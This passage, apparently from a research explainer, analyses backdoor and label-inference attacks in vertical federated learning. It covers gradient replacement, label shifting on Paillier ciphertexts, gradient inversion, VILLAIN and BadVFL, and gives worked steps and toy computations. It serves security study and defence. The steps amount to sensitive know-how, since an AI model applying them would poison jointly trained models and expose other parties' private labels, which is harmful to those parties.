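FATE's *Hetero-NN Tutorial* uses SSHE to train a model with 265 adjustable parameters, not counting the encrypted layer, on 569 medical records. Three passes through the data took 58 seconds, or about six and a half seconds per training step. An ordinary laptop would finish the same job in well under a second without encryption. Both parties ran on one machine, so communicating over a real network would add further delay. SSHE also does not support training on graphics processors, which rules out most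 large networks in practice. The passive party's bottom model in the example is an ordinary PyTorch network with a standard optimiser, which suggests that here too the passive party receives readable gradients for its embeddings.

SecretFlow, a platform from the Chinese company Ant Group, offers secure multi-party computation for linear models and decision trees. The basic training cycle it describes for neural networks has no encryption step. The programming interface has optional settings for compression and adding noise, both off by default, but no setting for encryption. SecretFlow's *SplitRec*, a version for recommendation systems, raises the question of whether the exchanged data could leak information. With these defaults, a dishonest passive party can copy the gradient of a known target-class customer just as in the unencrypted attack.

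## How can an attacker change an encrypted gradient without decrypting it?

In the encrypted protocol, the retailer receives one encrypted gradient for each customer in the batch, knows which customer each belongs to, and combines them on its own machines. Liu, Zou and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that a dishonest retailer can plant a backdoor during this step without decrypting anything. If it knows a customer's label, it can use label shifting, which adds encrypted constants to that customer's gradient to turn it into the gradient for another label. If it knows only a few customers who belong to the target class, it can use gradient replacement, which replaces a poisoned sample's encrypted gradient with a copy of one of theirs.

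### Label shifting

The unencrypted version of this attack moves the −1 in the gradient from the true class $y$ to the target class $\tau$. The attacker only has to add 1 to one entry and subtract 1 from another, and additive homomorphic encryption allows exactly that. Let $g_j$ be the $j$-th entry of the gradient that the bank computed. The retailer encrypts 1 and −1 with the public key and calculates

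$$\mathrm{Enc}(g'_j) = \begin{cases} \mathrm{Enc}(g_j)\cdot\mathrm{Enc}(-1) & \text{if } j = \tau \\ \mathrm{Enc}(g_j)\cdot\mathrm{Enc}(1) & \text{if } j = y \\ \mathrm{Enc}(g_j) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The ciphertext that the retailer receives for the true class contains $S_y - 1$, so adding an encryption of 1 produces an encryption of $S_y$, as the attack requires. The published formula is slightly misleading because it gives this entry as an encryption of $S_y$ plus an encryption of 1, which would come to $S_y + 1$.

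Suppose there are three classes, the model's softmax probabilities for a sample are (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), and the true class is the second. The gradient is then (0.2, −0.5, 0.3). An attacker whose target is the first class adds (−1, +1, 0) and gets (−0.8, 0.5, 0.3), which is the gradient the bank would have sent if the label had been the first class.

The toy Paillier key from earlier, with $n = 35$ and $n^2 = 1225$, is large enough to show this for the first entry. At a scale of 10, the bank encodes 0.2 as 2 and encrypts it with $r = 2$, which gives 53. The retailer has to subtract 1, or 10 at this scale. It encrypts −10 with $r = 1$, which gives 876, and multiplies the two ciphertexts:

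$$53 \times 876 = 46428 \equiv 1103 \pmod{1225}$$

The retailer has changed the number inside the ciphertext using only the public key. To check the result, the key holder would compute $1103^{12} \bmod 1225 = 316$, then $(316-1)/35 = 9$, and multiply by 3 to get 27. A value above $n/2$ stands for a negative number, so 27 means 27 − 35 = −8, or −0.8 after dividing by the scale of 10.

The second entry works the same way. The bank encodes −0.5 as −5, stores it as 30, and encrypts it with $r = 3$ to get 957. The retailer multiplies this by 351, an encryption of 10, and gets 257. Inside the ciphertext, 30 + 10 = 40 wraps around to 5, which is 0.5. The third entry stays as it is. (An encryption with $r = 1$ hides nothing, but the retailer has no reason to hide its own constants from itself.)

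Label shifting gives the attacker a large gradient while the model still predicts the true label, so the attacker needs no amplification factor. For example, if the model is 95% sure that a marked defaulter will default, the bank sends an encryption of (0.05, −0.05), and the shift turns it into an encryption of (−0.95, 0.95). The shifted gradient shrinks towards zero as the model learns the backdoor and starts to predict "repaid" for this record.

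The attacker does need the true label, and encryption prevents it from using the sign rule to find that label. Liu, Zou and colleagues propose inferring the labels from batch averages beforehand, in a separate training run. A wrong guess weakens the attack but doesn't cancel it. If the attacker in the three-class example wrongly guesses class 3, it adds (−1, 0, +1) and gets (−0.8, −0.5, 1.3). This gradient still pushes the output towards class 1, but it also still pushes towards the true class, and it pushes away from class 3 more strongly than any genuine gradient would.

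The attack also relies on a fixed top model, because with a trainable one the retailer can't tell which constants to add.

### Gradient replacement

Gradient replacement avoids both problems because the attacker copies a gradient without having to read it. Liu, Zou and colleagues write that the poisoned sample "steals a target's identity". The pseudocode in *Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks* pairs each poisoned sample $i$ with one known target-class sample $j$. The attacker copies embeddings in one direction and gradients in the other, so the two samples' roles are easy to confuse. The example below shows the exchange for a marked defaulter $i$ and a known repayer $j$ in the same batch.

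| Position in the batch | Embedding the retailer sends | Label the bank uses | Gradient the retailer uses for this record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known repayer $j$ | That of the marked defaulter $i$ | Repaid | The one returned for $j$ |
| Marked defaulter $i$ | Its own, or random numbers | Defaulted | $\gamma$ times the one returned for $j$ |

The retailer sends the defaulter's embedding to the bank in the repayer's position. When it applies the chain rule for the marked record, it replaces the defaulter's gradient with the one returned in the repayer's position, scaled by $\gamma$. The bank computed this gradient from the marked embedding, its own embedding for the repayer, and the label "repaid", so the result is close but not identical to what label shifting would have produced. The bank's features for a good customer already favour "repaid", so the gradient is usually smaller than one based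 on the defaulter's own account history, which is another reason to amplify it. The repayer's own update also uses a gradient that belongs to somebody else's embedding, but this does little harm when only a handful of known customers are involved.

The pseudocode picks $j$ at random from all the known samples and doesn't check that it is in the current batch. On the MNIST digits, with ten known samples and random batches of 64 (the size that Liu, Yi and Chen used in 2020), each known image would share its batch with an average of 0.63 marked images. Only about six of the 600 marked images would therefore have a known image in their batch in each pass through the data.

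An attacker can get around this by storing ciphertexts, much as the 2020 attack stored readable gradients. The third party creates a single key pair before training, so an old ciphertext remains valid. The stored gradient goes out of date, and it reflects the known customer's own embedding instead of the marked one. However, the attacker can use it in every batch. Changing the keys for each batch would prevent this reuse, but the attacker could still copy a ciphertext within a batch.

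Copying needs no homomorphic property. A ciphertext is just a long number, and whoever receives it can duplicate it under any encryption scheme. Scaling the hidden gradient by $\gamma$ does need one. In Paillier, the attacker raises the ciphertext to the power $\gamma$. In the toy example, squaring 1,103 gives 184 modulo 1,225, which decrypts to −16, so −0.8 has become −1.6. (A factor of 10 would overflow such a tiny modulus, but a real one has more than 600 digits.)

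When an honest retailer applies the chain rule, it already raises each encrypted gradient to a known power, the derivative of its own embedding. The attacker multiplies that exponent by $\gamma$ first, so it needs no extra operation on the ciphertext. The protocol is already slow, and the tampering adds almost nothing to its running time.

Encryption does make the attack less precise, because the retailer has to choose $\gamma$ without seeing the gradient it is amplifying. If the gradients were unencrypted, the retailer could see that a known customer's gradient had shrunk to (−0.05, 0.05) and choose another customer or a larger $\gamma$. With encryption, it can still roughly estimate the size of the gradients from its own decrypted batch averages.

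### What the other parties can see

The third party decrypts the retailer's local gradient, but it can't detect the manipulation because it sees only the masked values. In the earlier two-customer batch, the honest average was (0.73, −0.73), and the third party decrypted (413.23, −96.83) after the retailer had added its mask. If the retailer changes the label of the defaulter in that batch from "defaulted" to "repaid", the average becomes (−0.27, 0.27), and the third party decrypts (412.23, −95.83).

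A uniformly drawn mask hides the gradient completely, so no statistical test can distinguish an honest gradient from a poisoned one, regardless of the attacker's skill. The altered ciphertext is also a valid Paillier ciphertext, so it decrypts without error.

Without a mask, the third party would see an average of plausible size, but it could not recompute that average because it has no features, labels or embeddings. Removing the mask would also expose honest participants' gradients.

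During gradient replacement, the retailer may send the same vector for two different customers, or random numbers for a marked record. A bank that could read the embeddings might search for such duplicates or outliers. In the protocol with the third party, however, the bank receives the embeddings encrypted, and the random factor makes two encryptions of the same vector look unrelated. Villar shows in lecture slides that multiplying a Paillier ciphertext by $r^n$ for a fresh random $r$ produces a new ciphertext with the same message and independent randomness. For example, 1,103 and 671 both encrypt −8 under the toy key.

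So encryption hides the evidence of tampering along with the private data. The bank could learn more by reading the embeddings, though the retailer would lose some privacy, but even then label shifting would not make any single embedding look unusual.

### Malleability and chosen-ciphertext security

An encryption scheme is malleable if someone can alter a ciphertext so that its plaintext changes in a predictable way. In most applications this is a defect, because a fraudster who intercepts an encrypted payment order could add 1,000 to the amount without learning what the amount was. Homomorphic encryption is malleable by design, because nobody could compute on the ciphertexts otherwise.

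No malleable encryption scheme is secure against adaptive chosen-ciphertext attacks. In the standard test for this security, the attacker picks two messages, a challenger encrypts one of them at random, and the attacker must say which. The attacker may ask for the decryption of any other ciphertext, before or after seeing the challenger's. A scheme passes if the attacker does practically no better than guessing.

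The toy example contains a winning strategy against Paillier. Suppose the attacker chose the messages 2 and 7 and the challenge is 53. The attacker may not ask for the decryption of 53, so it multiplies 53 by 876, which encrypts −10, and submits the result, 1,103. It learns that 1,103 decrypts to −8, adds back 10, and knows that the message was 2. The same strategy works at any key length and doesn't require factoring $n$ or finding any weakness in the arithmetic.

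According to Loftus, May and colleagues, it is well known that any scheme that supports a homomorphic operation fails this test. Some schemes that support only one such operation pass a weaker version, in which the attacker loses access to decryption before seeing the challenge. Cryptographers call this a lunchtime attack, after an intruder who can use a colleague's decryption machine only while the colleague is at lunch.

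*New Limits for Homomorphic Encryption* (Schäge and Vorstermans, 2025) gives a similar negative result for an even more limited attacker, who can only ask whether a given ciphertext contains a given message. It shows that a wide class of schemes, including Paillier, cannot be proven secure against this attacker.

In 2016, Gong and colleagues tried to resolve this conflict with an additively homomorphic scheme that was very similar to Paillier and supposedly withstood adaptive chosen-ciphertext attacks. Lee, Ling and Wang (2016), in *Analysis of Gong et al.'s CCA2-Secure Homomorphic Encryption*, noted that the scheme's designers had not specified how to add two ciphertexts. Lee and colleagues concluded that the scheme could hardly keep the additive property without modification, and they also found a flaw in its decryption procedure.

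A more promising idea is to limit which operations can be applied to a ciphertext. In *Homomorphic Encryption with CCA Security*, Prabhakaran and Rosulek (2008) study schemes that let anyone apply a chosen set of functions to an encrypted message but prevent every other change. In vertical federated learning, it is hard to choose a set that allows training but blocks the attacks. An honest retailer has to multiply gradients by known numbers for the chain rule, add them together for the batch average, and add a number of its own choosing as a mask. Label shifting and gradient replacement use these same operations. A rule that blocked the attacks would have to tie each ciphertext to the correct customer and the correct derivative, and ordinary encryption cannot check either.

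The chosen-ciphertext test also resembles the training protocol, despite its artificial rules, because the third party is in effect a decryption service. The published protocol doesn't stop the retailer from masking a single customer's encrypted gradient and submitting it in place of a batch average. The third party would decrypt it without noticing, and the retailer could then remove the mask and learn the label. This would break the protocol, whereas the batch-inference attack works for a retailer that follows it.

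Digital signatures, the usual defense against tampering, don't help against either method. If the bank signs its encrypted gradients, the retailer can confirm that nobody changed them in transit. But the retailer is the attacker, and it changes them after they arrive.

### Control of the bottom model

A simpler reason why encrypting the messages cannot stop a backdoor is that the retailer controls its own bottom model. After the third party returns the decrypted average, the retailer can ignore it, reverse it or add to it, and the other parties cannot inspect the resulting parameters. Zhao and colleagues count manipulating received gradients among the ordinary capabilities of a passive party.

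Under a fixed sum, such an attacker could plant the backdoor without altering any gradient ciphertext. It would leave the marked records out of its encrypted average and train its model honestly on the rest. In a separate plaintext step, it would train the same model to give a large "repaid" output whenever the trigger is present. It would only need to know which entry of its embedding stands for "repaid".

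With a trainable top model, the entries of the embedding have no fixed meaning, so the attacker doesn't know which direction leads to the target class. Copying a ciphertext lets the attacker use that direction without learning it. The attacker can instead compute its own embedding for a customer it knows to have repaid, and train its model to give marked records similar embeddings.

Malleability matters more where the attacker does not control its own parameters. In the logistic regression system of Hardy and colleagues, the coordinator holds and updates all the weights, but the retailer still handles an encrypted multiplier for each customer, in which the label $y$ appears as $-\tfrac{1}{2}y$. Changing the label from −1 ("defaulted") to 1 ("repaid") lowers the multiplier by exactly 1. The retailer can therefore add an encrypted −1 to a marked defaulter's multiplier to make it match that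 of a customer who repaid. If the row may have no match at the bank, the retailer would subtract the encrypted match indicator instead, so that unmatched rows still contribute nothing. It then sends the altered multiplier, still encrypted, to the bank, which uses it to compute its own part of the gradient. The false label would therefore influence the bank's weights as well as the retailer's, which label shifting cannot do in the neural-network protocol.

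### The 2021 experiments

Liu, Zou and colleagues tested gradient replacement on three kinds of data but did not report a separate test of label shifting. The attacker was a passive party that knew ten randomly chosen samples of the target class.

| Data | Classes | Attacker's features | Bottom model | Marked training samples | Marked test samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | Half of each digit | Two layers, 32 middle units | 600 of 60,000 | 100 of 10,000 |
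| NUS-WIDE | 5 | 1,000 text features | Two layers, 32 middle units | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| CIFAR | 20 | Half of each photograph | ResNet18 | 100 of 10,000 | 20 of 2,000 |

The CIFAR images came from 20 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. Their trigger was two green and two magenta pixels near the lower right corner. The MNIST and NUS-WIDE triggers were the same as in 2020.

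The success rates above 90% mentioned earlier come from some of these settings. Main task accuracy stayed high over a range of amplification factors. The paper plots these results as curves without giving exact figures in a table. It uses $\gamma = 10$ in its later experiments on defences.

The CIFAR result in particular comes from only 20 marked test images, so each one moves the success rate by five percentage points. Even if the model had misclassified 18 of them as the attacker wanted, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 68% to 99%. The attacker was also relatively well informed, because the ten known images made up 2% of the target class's 500 training images, compared with less than 0.2% on MNIST.

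Another experiment on the same 20 classes divided each image among four parties. Three passive parties worked together, each adding one coloured pixel to its own part of the image. Without any defence, this attack was much stronger than the one by a single party, even though its trigger was one pixel smaller. This is probably because the attackers supplied three of the four embeddings in the sum, so they could more easily outweigh the honest party's embedding.

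The paper doesn't state a key length, an encryption library or a running time, and its experiments probably simulated the protocol with unencrypted numbers. At the optimistic speed of 160,000 encrypted multiplications a second assumed earlier, a single pass of ResNet18 through the 10,000 CIFAR images would take about eight days.

This weakens the central claim less than it may seem, because Paillier decryption returns the same sums as ordinary arithmetic, apart from rounding. A simulated attack should therefore produce almost the same trained model as an encrypted one. The algebra shows that the retailer can alter the ciphertexts, and the experiments show that gradients altered this way can create a backdoor. Neither shows how the attack performs when the bank has to replace softmax with an approximation, which distorts the gradients of confident predictions for both honest and poisoned samples.

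The work later appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Big Data* in 2024, and *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) cites that version. *Defending Batch Level Label Attacks*, a set of reading notes on the article, lists its main contributions as the attacks on labels and gradients, the original defence and an enhanced form of it. The notes do not list measurements on real ciphertexts. Such a test would be practical for the smaller models. At the same assumed speed, the encrypted multiplications for one pass through the training data would take at least 80 minutes on MNIST and a little over three hours on NUS-WIDE.

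## Can the attacker still learn labels when messages are encrypted?

The attacker can often still learn the labels. Encryption hides the gradient for each customer, but the retailer needs its own local gradient unencrypted to update its bottom model. That gradient is averaged over the batch and still carries information about the labels. Liu, Zou and colleagues showed that the retailer can calculate every label exactly in a small batch and work out most of them in larger ones.

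### Why an attacker wants the labels

Label shifting requires the true label of every marked record. Gradient replacement can work with a single known sample of the target class, so *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* overstates the case when it calls label inference a prerequisite for targeted backdoors. Still, knowing more labels would make gradient replacement easier. A random batch of 64 digits contains about six images of any given class, so an attacker that knew all the labels would nearly always find a target-class image to pair with a marked one. With only ten known images, the attacker rarely finds one.

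The retailer can collect the labels without breaking any rule, since it only analyses numbers it receives under the protocol. It may not need a separate training run, because it could behave honestly during the first pass through the data and start shifting labels in the second, when every customer appears again.

### Solving for the hidden gradients

The recovery theorem concerns the last layer of the retailer's bottom model. For each sample, this layer receives $M$ numbers from the layer before it and turns them into $C$ outputs, one per class. For a batch of $B$ samples, the local gradient of the layer's weights is

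$$Q = UA$$

The retailer knows $Q$, a table of $C$ rows and $M$ columns, because the third party decrypts it. The retailer also knows $A$, the layer's inputs with one row per sample, because it computes them from its own features. Only $U$ is hidden. Each of its columns holds one sample's gradient divided by $B$. Each row of $Q$ belongs to one class and gives $M$ equations in $B$ unknowns.

If the rank of $A$ (its number of linearly independent rows) is at least $B$, the equations have exactly one solution for $U$. Since $A$ has only $B$ rows, this means that no sample's inputs are a weighted sum of the other samples' inputs, which is possible only if $B$ is at most $M$. The retailer can then solve for $U$ and find the negative entry in each column, as it would with unencrypted gradients.

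Suppose a batch has two customers, whose inputs to the last layer are (1, 2) and (3, 1), and the row of $Q$ for the class "defaulted" is (0.5, −0.5). The retailer has to solve

$$u_1 + 3u_2 = 0.5, \qquad 2u_1 + u_2 = -0.5$$

The solution is $U = (-0.4, 0.3)$, so the first customer defaulted and the second did not. The retailer can also double these values to undo the averaging, which gives −0.8 and 0.6, and infer that the joint model predicted a 20% chance of default for the first customer and 60% for the second.

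The retailer can still learn some labels when the batch exceeds the limit. Suppose a third customer has inputs (4, 3), the sum of the other two rows, and the row of $Q$ is (0.4, −0.2). There are then infinitely many solutions, all of the form $(-0.3+t,\ 0.1+t,\ 0.1-t)$. But each entry is a third of a number between −1 and 1, so $t$ must lie between about −0.03 and 0.23. Throughout that range, the first entry is negative and the second is positive, so the retailer knows the first two customers' labels for certain, but not the third's.

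All of this works only because the retailer knows which customers are in the batch. In *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2024) give this knowledge as one reason vertical learning is more exposed than horizontal learning.

### Gradient inversion for larger batches

The small networks used for the digits and NUS-WIDE had 32 units before the last layer, so the theorem covers batches of at most 32. For larger batches, Liu, Zou and colleagues use gradient inversion, which searches for labels that would produce the observed gradient.

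The attacker starts with a random guess $y_i'$ for each label in the batch and a random guess $H_i'$ for what the active party's bottom model put out. It combines these guesses with its own real embeddings, calculates the local gradient they would have produced, and compares it with the one it received. It then adjusts the guesses by gradient descent to reduce the mismatch:

$$\min_{H',\,y'} \left\| \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} \frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_k}\, \ell\big(\mathrm{softmax}(H_i^k + H_i'),\, y_i'\big) - \nabla_k \ell \right\|^2$$

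Many combinations of guesses fit equally well. This hinders the attacker little, because the attacker doesn't need the exact values of $H_i'$, only the class that each $y_i'$ indicates.

| Batch size | Labels recovered, CIFAR-10 | Labels recovered, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 97.7% | 99.9% |
| 512 | 93.4% | 96.9% |
| 2,048 | 89.3% | 92.2% |

These figures are high for an attacker that sees one average over 2,048 images, but the earlier layers help explain them. The theorem uses only the last layer, yet the gradient of every weight in the retailer's model is a weighted sum of the same hidden values, with coefficients that the retailer can calculate. Each gradient therefore gives the retailer an equation. The bottom model in this test was ResNet20, which has about 270,000 weights in its standard form, while a batch of 2,048 images with ten classes has 20,480 unknowns. Many of the extra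 equations may be nearly redundant, but they narrow the search considerably.

The attacker recovered labels more accurately with 100 classes than with ten. Liu, Zou and colleagues suggest this is because fewer combinations of labels fit the same average when the labels are more varied. The effect has a limit, since accuracy fell again when they used all 81 classes of NUS-WIDE.

An attacker can also improve this accuracy by repeating the inference, since each image appears in a new random batch on every pass. If the errors were independent, taking the majority of three attempts would raise accuracy from 89.3% to about 97%. The real gain would be smaller because some images are probably harder to label in every batch.

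Fu and colleagues' earlier attacks, which use a few labelled examples to complete the attacker's bottom model, did much worse in the same comparison. Even with 12 labelled images per class, the better of the two recovered 74.8% of the labels on CIFAR-10 and 33.5% on CIFAR-100. But those attacks are meant for a trainable top model, which gradient inversion cannot handle.

### When the top model is trainable or the gradient stays secret

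Gradient inversion assumes that the attacker can reproduce everything between its embeddings and the loss, so the top model must be fixed and the attacker must know the loss function. The attacker must also receive its local gradient decrypted.

With a trainable top model, the retailer can still solve for the gradient of each customer's embedding if the batch is small enough, but it can no longer get the label from the sign rule. This may not protect the labels much when there are only two classes. *LEA* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists two methods that separate the classes by the length or direction of the per-sample gradients, even when the top model is trainable. A retailer that has recovered the gradient of one known repayer also has it in readable form for gradient replacement, so it can choose the amplification factor more carefully.

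Secret sharing removes the leak. *Is Vertical Logistic Regression Privacy-Preserving?* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) mentions a design in which each party only ever holds random shares of the gradients, so the retailer would have no $Q$ to work with. The retailer's weights must also stay secret-shared, since anyone who can compare the weights before and after a step can calculate the gradient. The bottom model itself must therefore run under secure computation, which is computationally demanding for anything larger than a linear model.

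### Logistic regression

Before the 2021 theorem, *Parallel Distributed Logistic Regression for Vertical Federated Learning without Third-Party Coordinator* (2019) warned that a passive party can solve for the encrypted residuals, and so learn the labels, if it has at least as many features as there are samples.

Hu and colleagues worked this out in detail for protocols that replace the logistic loss with the Taylor approximation. For each customer, the hidden number is

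$$f_i = \theta^{\top} x_i - 2y_i$$

where $y_i$ is 1 or −1. A retailer whose feature count is at least the batch size can solve for every $f_i$. As long as the score $\theta^{\top} x_i$ lies between −2 and 2, the sign of $f_i$ is the opposite of the label's. Confident correct predictions break the rule, because the approximation gives them a gradient with the wrong sign.

Scores are small early in training, and Hu and colleagues prove a lower bound on how long they stay small. If the weights start at zero and the features are scaled to a length of at most 1, the sign is reliable for at least $\log 2 / \log(1+\eta/4)$ steps, where $\eta$ is the step size. At a step size of 0.01, that is 277 steps. In their setup, with batches of 256, one pass through 27,000 credit-card customers takes about 106 steps, so the retailer would see every customer well before the guarantee ended. Starting from large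 random weights defeats the rule but makes training less efficient.

Increasing the batch size stops only a retailer that follows the protocol. A dishonest retailer can invent extra features by drawing random numbers, then multiply the encrypted values by them to get extra equations. The party that decrypts would normally refuse the extra ciphertexts, so the retailer packs several results into one ciphertext, much as the number 345,012 can carry both 345 and 12. A 2,048-bit Paillier key leaves room for 31 results of 64 bits each, which makes the largest vulnerable batch 31 times as big. The retailer adds its usual random mask, and the other side notices nothing. The packing uses the same operations on ciphertexts as label shifting.

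The credit data have 23 features split between two parties, so the retailer has 11 or 12. If it followed the protocol, it could not solve for a batch of 256 examples, but packing raises the limit to at least 341. The experiments tested only the sign rule and assumed the values had already been solved for. On a subset of MNIST with only zeros and ones, the rule recovered every label for many passes through the data. On the credit data, it sometimes failed when the weights started from random values, which are relatively large in a model with so few features.

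### Decision trees

In SecureBoost and similar systems, the passive party never receives a decrypted gradient, so neither the theorem nor gradient inversion applies. Labels leak instead through the groups of customers in each branch, because training puts customers with the same outcome together.

In *Eliminating Label Leakage in Tree-Based Vertical Federated Learning*, Takahashi, Liu and Liu (2023) turn these groupings into a network by linking customers who end up in the same leaf. Their attack, ID2Graph, finds tightly connected communities in the network, then clusters the customers by community and by the attacker's own features. It requires no known labels, but it produces unnamed groups, so the attacker has to find out by other means which group defaulted.

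*Hyperparameter Optimization for SecureBoost via Constrained Multi-Objective Federated Learning* measured the leak with a similar attack in which the attacker knows one label in each cluster. On an artificial dataset whose test samples were split evenly between two classes, the attack recovered up to 84% of the labels, compared with 50% for guessing. Some tree systems add secure multi-party computation to hide the groupings too, but this makes training much more resource-intensive.

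### Guessing labels from clusters

The most recent attack on averaged gradients, Jiang and colleagues' label enumeration attack, doesn't need a small batch or a fixed top model. The passive party sorts its samples into as many clusters as there are classes, without knowing which cluster corresponds to which class. For each possible assignment of classes to clusters, it trains a copy of its model for a single round and compares the resulting gradient with the one it received in the first round of real training. It then picks the assignment whose gradient is most similar.

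With two classes, the attacker compares only two assignments. On a breast cancer dataset with a trainable top model, the correct assignment had a cosine similarity of 0.87 to the real gradient and the wrong one had −0.70, on a scale from −1 to 1. Ten classes would require more than 3.6 million copies, which Jiang and colleagues estimate would take about three years. A shortcut that tests two clusters at a time needs 190 copies and took 82 minutes. On MNIST, with the attacker holding 18 of the 28 rows of each digit, the shortcut recovered 94.0% of the labels under a fixed top model and 82.8% under a trainable one.

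The result for trainable top models depends on both the real top model and the attacker's imitation starting with only positive weights. Standard initialization methods draw positive and negative weights equally often, so the tests don't cover an active party that uses one of these methods.

The attack also assumes that the passive party's data fall into clusters that match the labels. *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks* questions this assumption for methods that infer labels from clusters or from the outputs of a trained bottom model. When it assigned new labels that no longer followed the clusters, the accuracy of existing attacks dropped sharply or collapsed. It did not test label enumeration, but the same objection applies. The assumption suits handwritten digits, which form clear visual groups, but it may fail for loan defaults, because customers who default may have little in common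 in their shopping.

Jiang and colleagues tested their attack on loan data and report about 94% accuracy with neural networks and 81% to 84% with logistic regression. But the dataset has roughly ten times as many customers in one class as in the other, so an attacker that always guessed the larger class would be right about 91% of the time.

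## Which other backdoor attacks would encryption stop?

Gradient replacement works despite encryption because the attacker can copy a gradient without reading it. Later attacks differ in what the attacker must read. Some require each sample's gradient, which the encrypted protocol hides. Others require only the attacker's own embeddings, which it computes on its own machines. In one recent attack, the attacker does nothing wrong until the finished model is in use.

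This comparison assumes the protocol with the trusted third party, in which the retailer holds one ciphertext per customer and can read only a batch average. Researchers have rarely tested the later attacks against such a protocol, so most of the conclusions here come from analyzing the algorithms.

### Attacks that need readable per-sample gradients

VILLAIN, the 2023 attack by Bai and colleagues, targets the bank's top model. The retailer adds a trigger to the embeddings of customers who repaid. The bank trains on these embeddings with the correct label, "repaid", and its top model learns to treat the trigger as a sign of repayment. This is a clean-label attack, meaning every poisoned sample keeps its true label. Adding the trigger to defaulters' embeddings would teach the top model the opposite, so the retailer must first find repayers. It starts with one known repayer and works as follows.

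1. The retailer trains honestly for the first several passes through the data, until the model is reasonably stable.
2. When customer $i$ comes up in a batch, it sends the real embedding and records the returned gradient $g_i$.
3. The next time customer $i$ comes up, it sends the known repayer's embedding instead and records the new gradient $\hat g_i$.
4. It classifies the customer as a repayer if the gradient was small to begin with and the swap did not enlarge it much:

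$$\frac{\|\hat g_i\|}{\|g_i\|} \le \theta \quad\text{and}\quad \|g_i\| \le \mu$$

Here $\theta$ and $\mu$ are thresholds, and the double bars denote a vector's length. The test works because a gradient is long when the model is badly wrong. If the top model is a fixed sum and there are two classes, the gradient's length is $\sqrt 2$ times the probability given to the wrong class. Suppose the model gives the correct class a probability of 90% for two customers, the first a repayer and the second a defaulter, so both gradients have length 0.14. Replacing each customer's embedding with the known repayer's might lower that probability to 88% for the first customer, which gives a length of 0.17 and a ratio of 1.2. For the second, it might drop to 30%, which gives a length of 0.99 and a ratio of 7. With a trainable top model, the lengths also depend on its weights, but the principle is the same.

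Swapping every customer's embedding would disturb training, so the retailer trains a small classifier on the results so far and tests only the most promising candidates, 14 out of each batch of 128 on CIFAR-10. It also varies the embedding it swaps in, because the bank might notice the same vector arriving for many customers.

The trigger repeats a pattern of two positive values followed by two negative ones. The retailer adds it at the positions where its embeddings vary most, which makes the trigger harder to spot. During training, the retailer randomly drops parts of the trigger and rescales it by a factor between 0.6 and 1.2, so the top model doesn't depend on one exact version. To get an applicant approved later, the retailer adds the full trigger to that person's embedding. Bai and colleagues report average success rates from 93% on ImageNette, a set of photographs, to 100% on MNIST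 and a consumer credit dataset, with two participants and 1% of the embeddings poisoned.

Encryption would block the label search, because the retailer couldn't measure the length of an encrypted gradient. This conclusion is deduced from Bai and colleagues' statement that their label inference uses only the returned gradients. They leave encrypted systems to future work.

The poisoning step would still work, since the retailer can add its pattern before encrypting an embedding. An experiment in the VILLAIN paper suggests how much of the attack would remain. Bai and colleagues kept the trigger but replaced their label search with Fu and colleagues' passive method, which needs a few labelled examples.

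| Data | Success rate with VILLAIN's label search | Success rate with passive label inference |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 79.0% |
| ImageNette | 92.8% | 76.0% |
| Bank Marketing | 97.8% | 90.3% |
| Give-Me-Some-Credit | 100% | 100% |

The attack became weaker on three of these datasets but still worked on all of them. On CIFAR-10, the trigger mattered far more than the label search. When Bai and colleagues kept their own search but used a plain fixed pattern without the randomisation, the success rate fell to 23.7%. The experiment used no encryption. The passive method normally needs a fully trained bottom model, so an attacker might have to wait until late in training or until a second run.

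Xuan and colleagues published an attack called BadVFL in the same year. It also starts from one known target-class sample, but it compares the directions of gradients instead of their lengths. In each batch, the retailer replaces its features for five randomly chosen customers with those of the known repayer. It then calculates the cosine similarity between each returned gradient and the known repayer's gradient. If the similarity is above 0.6, the retailer treats that customer as a repayer too.

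Xuan and colleagues justify this with a linear top model, for which they give the gradient simply as the weights of the true class. This leaves out the predicted probabilities, but the idea holds up well with two classes. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the weights that the top model applies to the retailer's embedding for "repaid" and "defaulted", and let $S_1$ be the predicted probability of repayment. The exact gradient is

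$$-(1-S_1)(w_1-w_2) \ \text{ for a repayer}, \qquad S_1(w_1-w_2) \ \text{ for a defaulter}$$

The two point in exactly opposite directions, regardless of the model's confidence. With more classes, the directions also depend on the probabilities, and the separation is less clear.

Once the retailer has found enough repayers, it replaces each one's features with those of a random customer from the same batch and adds the trigger. The bank still labels them all "repaid". The replacement features have nothing to do with whether these customers repaid, so the trigger is the only thing the retailer sends for them that predicts the label.

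Encryption should also block this label search, though this is again a deduction. An additive scheme cannot multiply two encrypted gradients to compare them. Even if the retailer had a readable copy of the known repayer's gradient, it could calculate only an encrypted similarity score that it couldn't read. Encryption would not affect the feature swapping or the trigger.

*Label-Free Backdoor Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents LFBA, an attack designed to work without even the one known sample. It has the following steps.

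1. The malicious party collects the gradients of its own embeddings, which reflect the meaning of the hidden labels.
2. It uses them to assemble a set of samples that appear to share a class.
3. It adds a fixed trigger to its raw features for these samples.
4. It selectively switches poisoned samples during training, to disrupt what the model learns from their original features.
5. At prediction time, it adds the trigger to the features of whichever samples it wants to misclassify.

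Shen and colleagues found that a model tends to ignore the trigger when the original features already predict the label well. The fourth step addresses this problem, as does the feature swapping in Xuan and colleagues' attack.

A group of similar samples is less useful than a known class, because the retailer may not know whether its group contains repayers or defaulters. Zhao and colleagues list LFBA as needing to identify target-class samples, although Shen and colleagues present it as needing no label information. Either way, this form of the attack depends on per-sample gradients, so encryption should stop it.

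An attacker could get around the encryption in all three cases. If the batches are small enough, it can still solve for the hidden gradients from its batch average. Bai and colleagues used batches of 50 to 1,000 samples, and whether those are small enough would depend on the size of the layer before the embedding. A retailer that gets its labels some other way can skip the search and start poisoning.

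### Attacks that use the attacker's own embeddings

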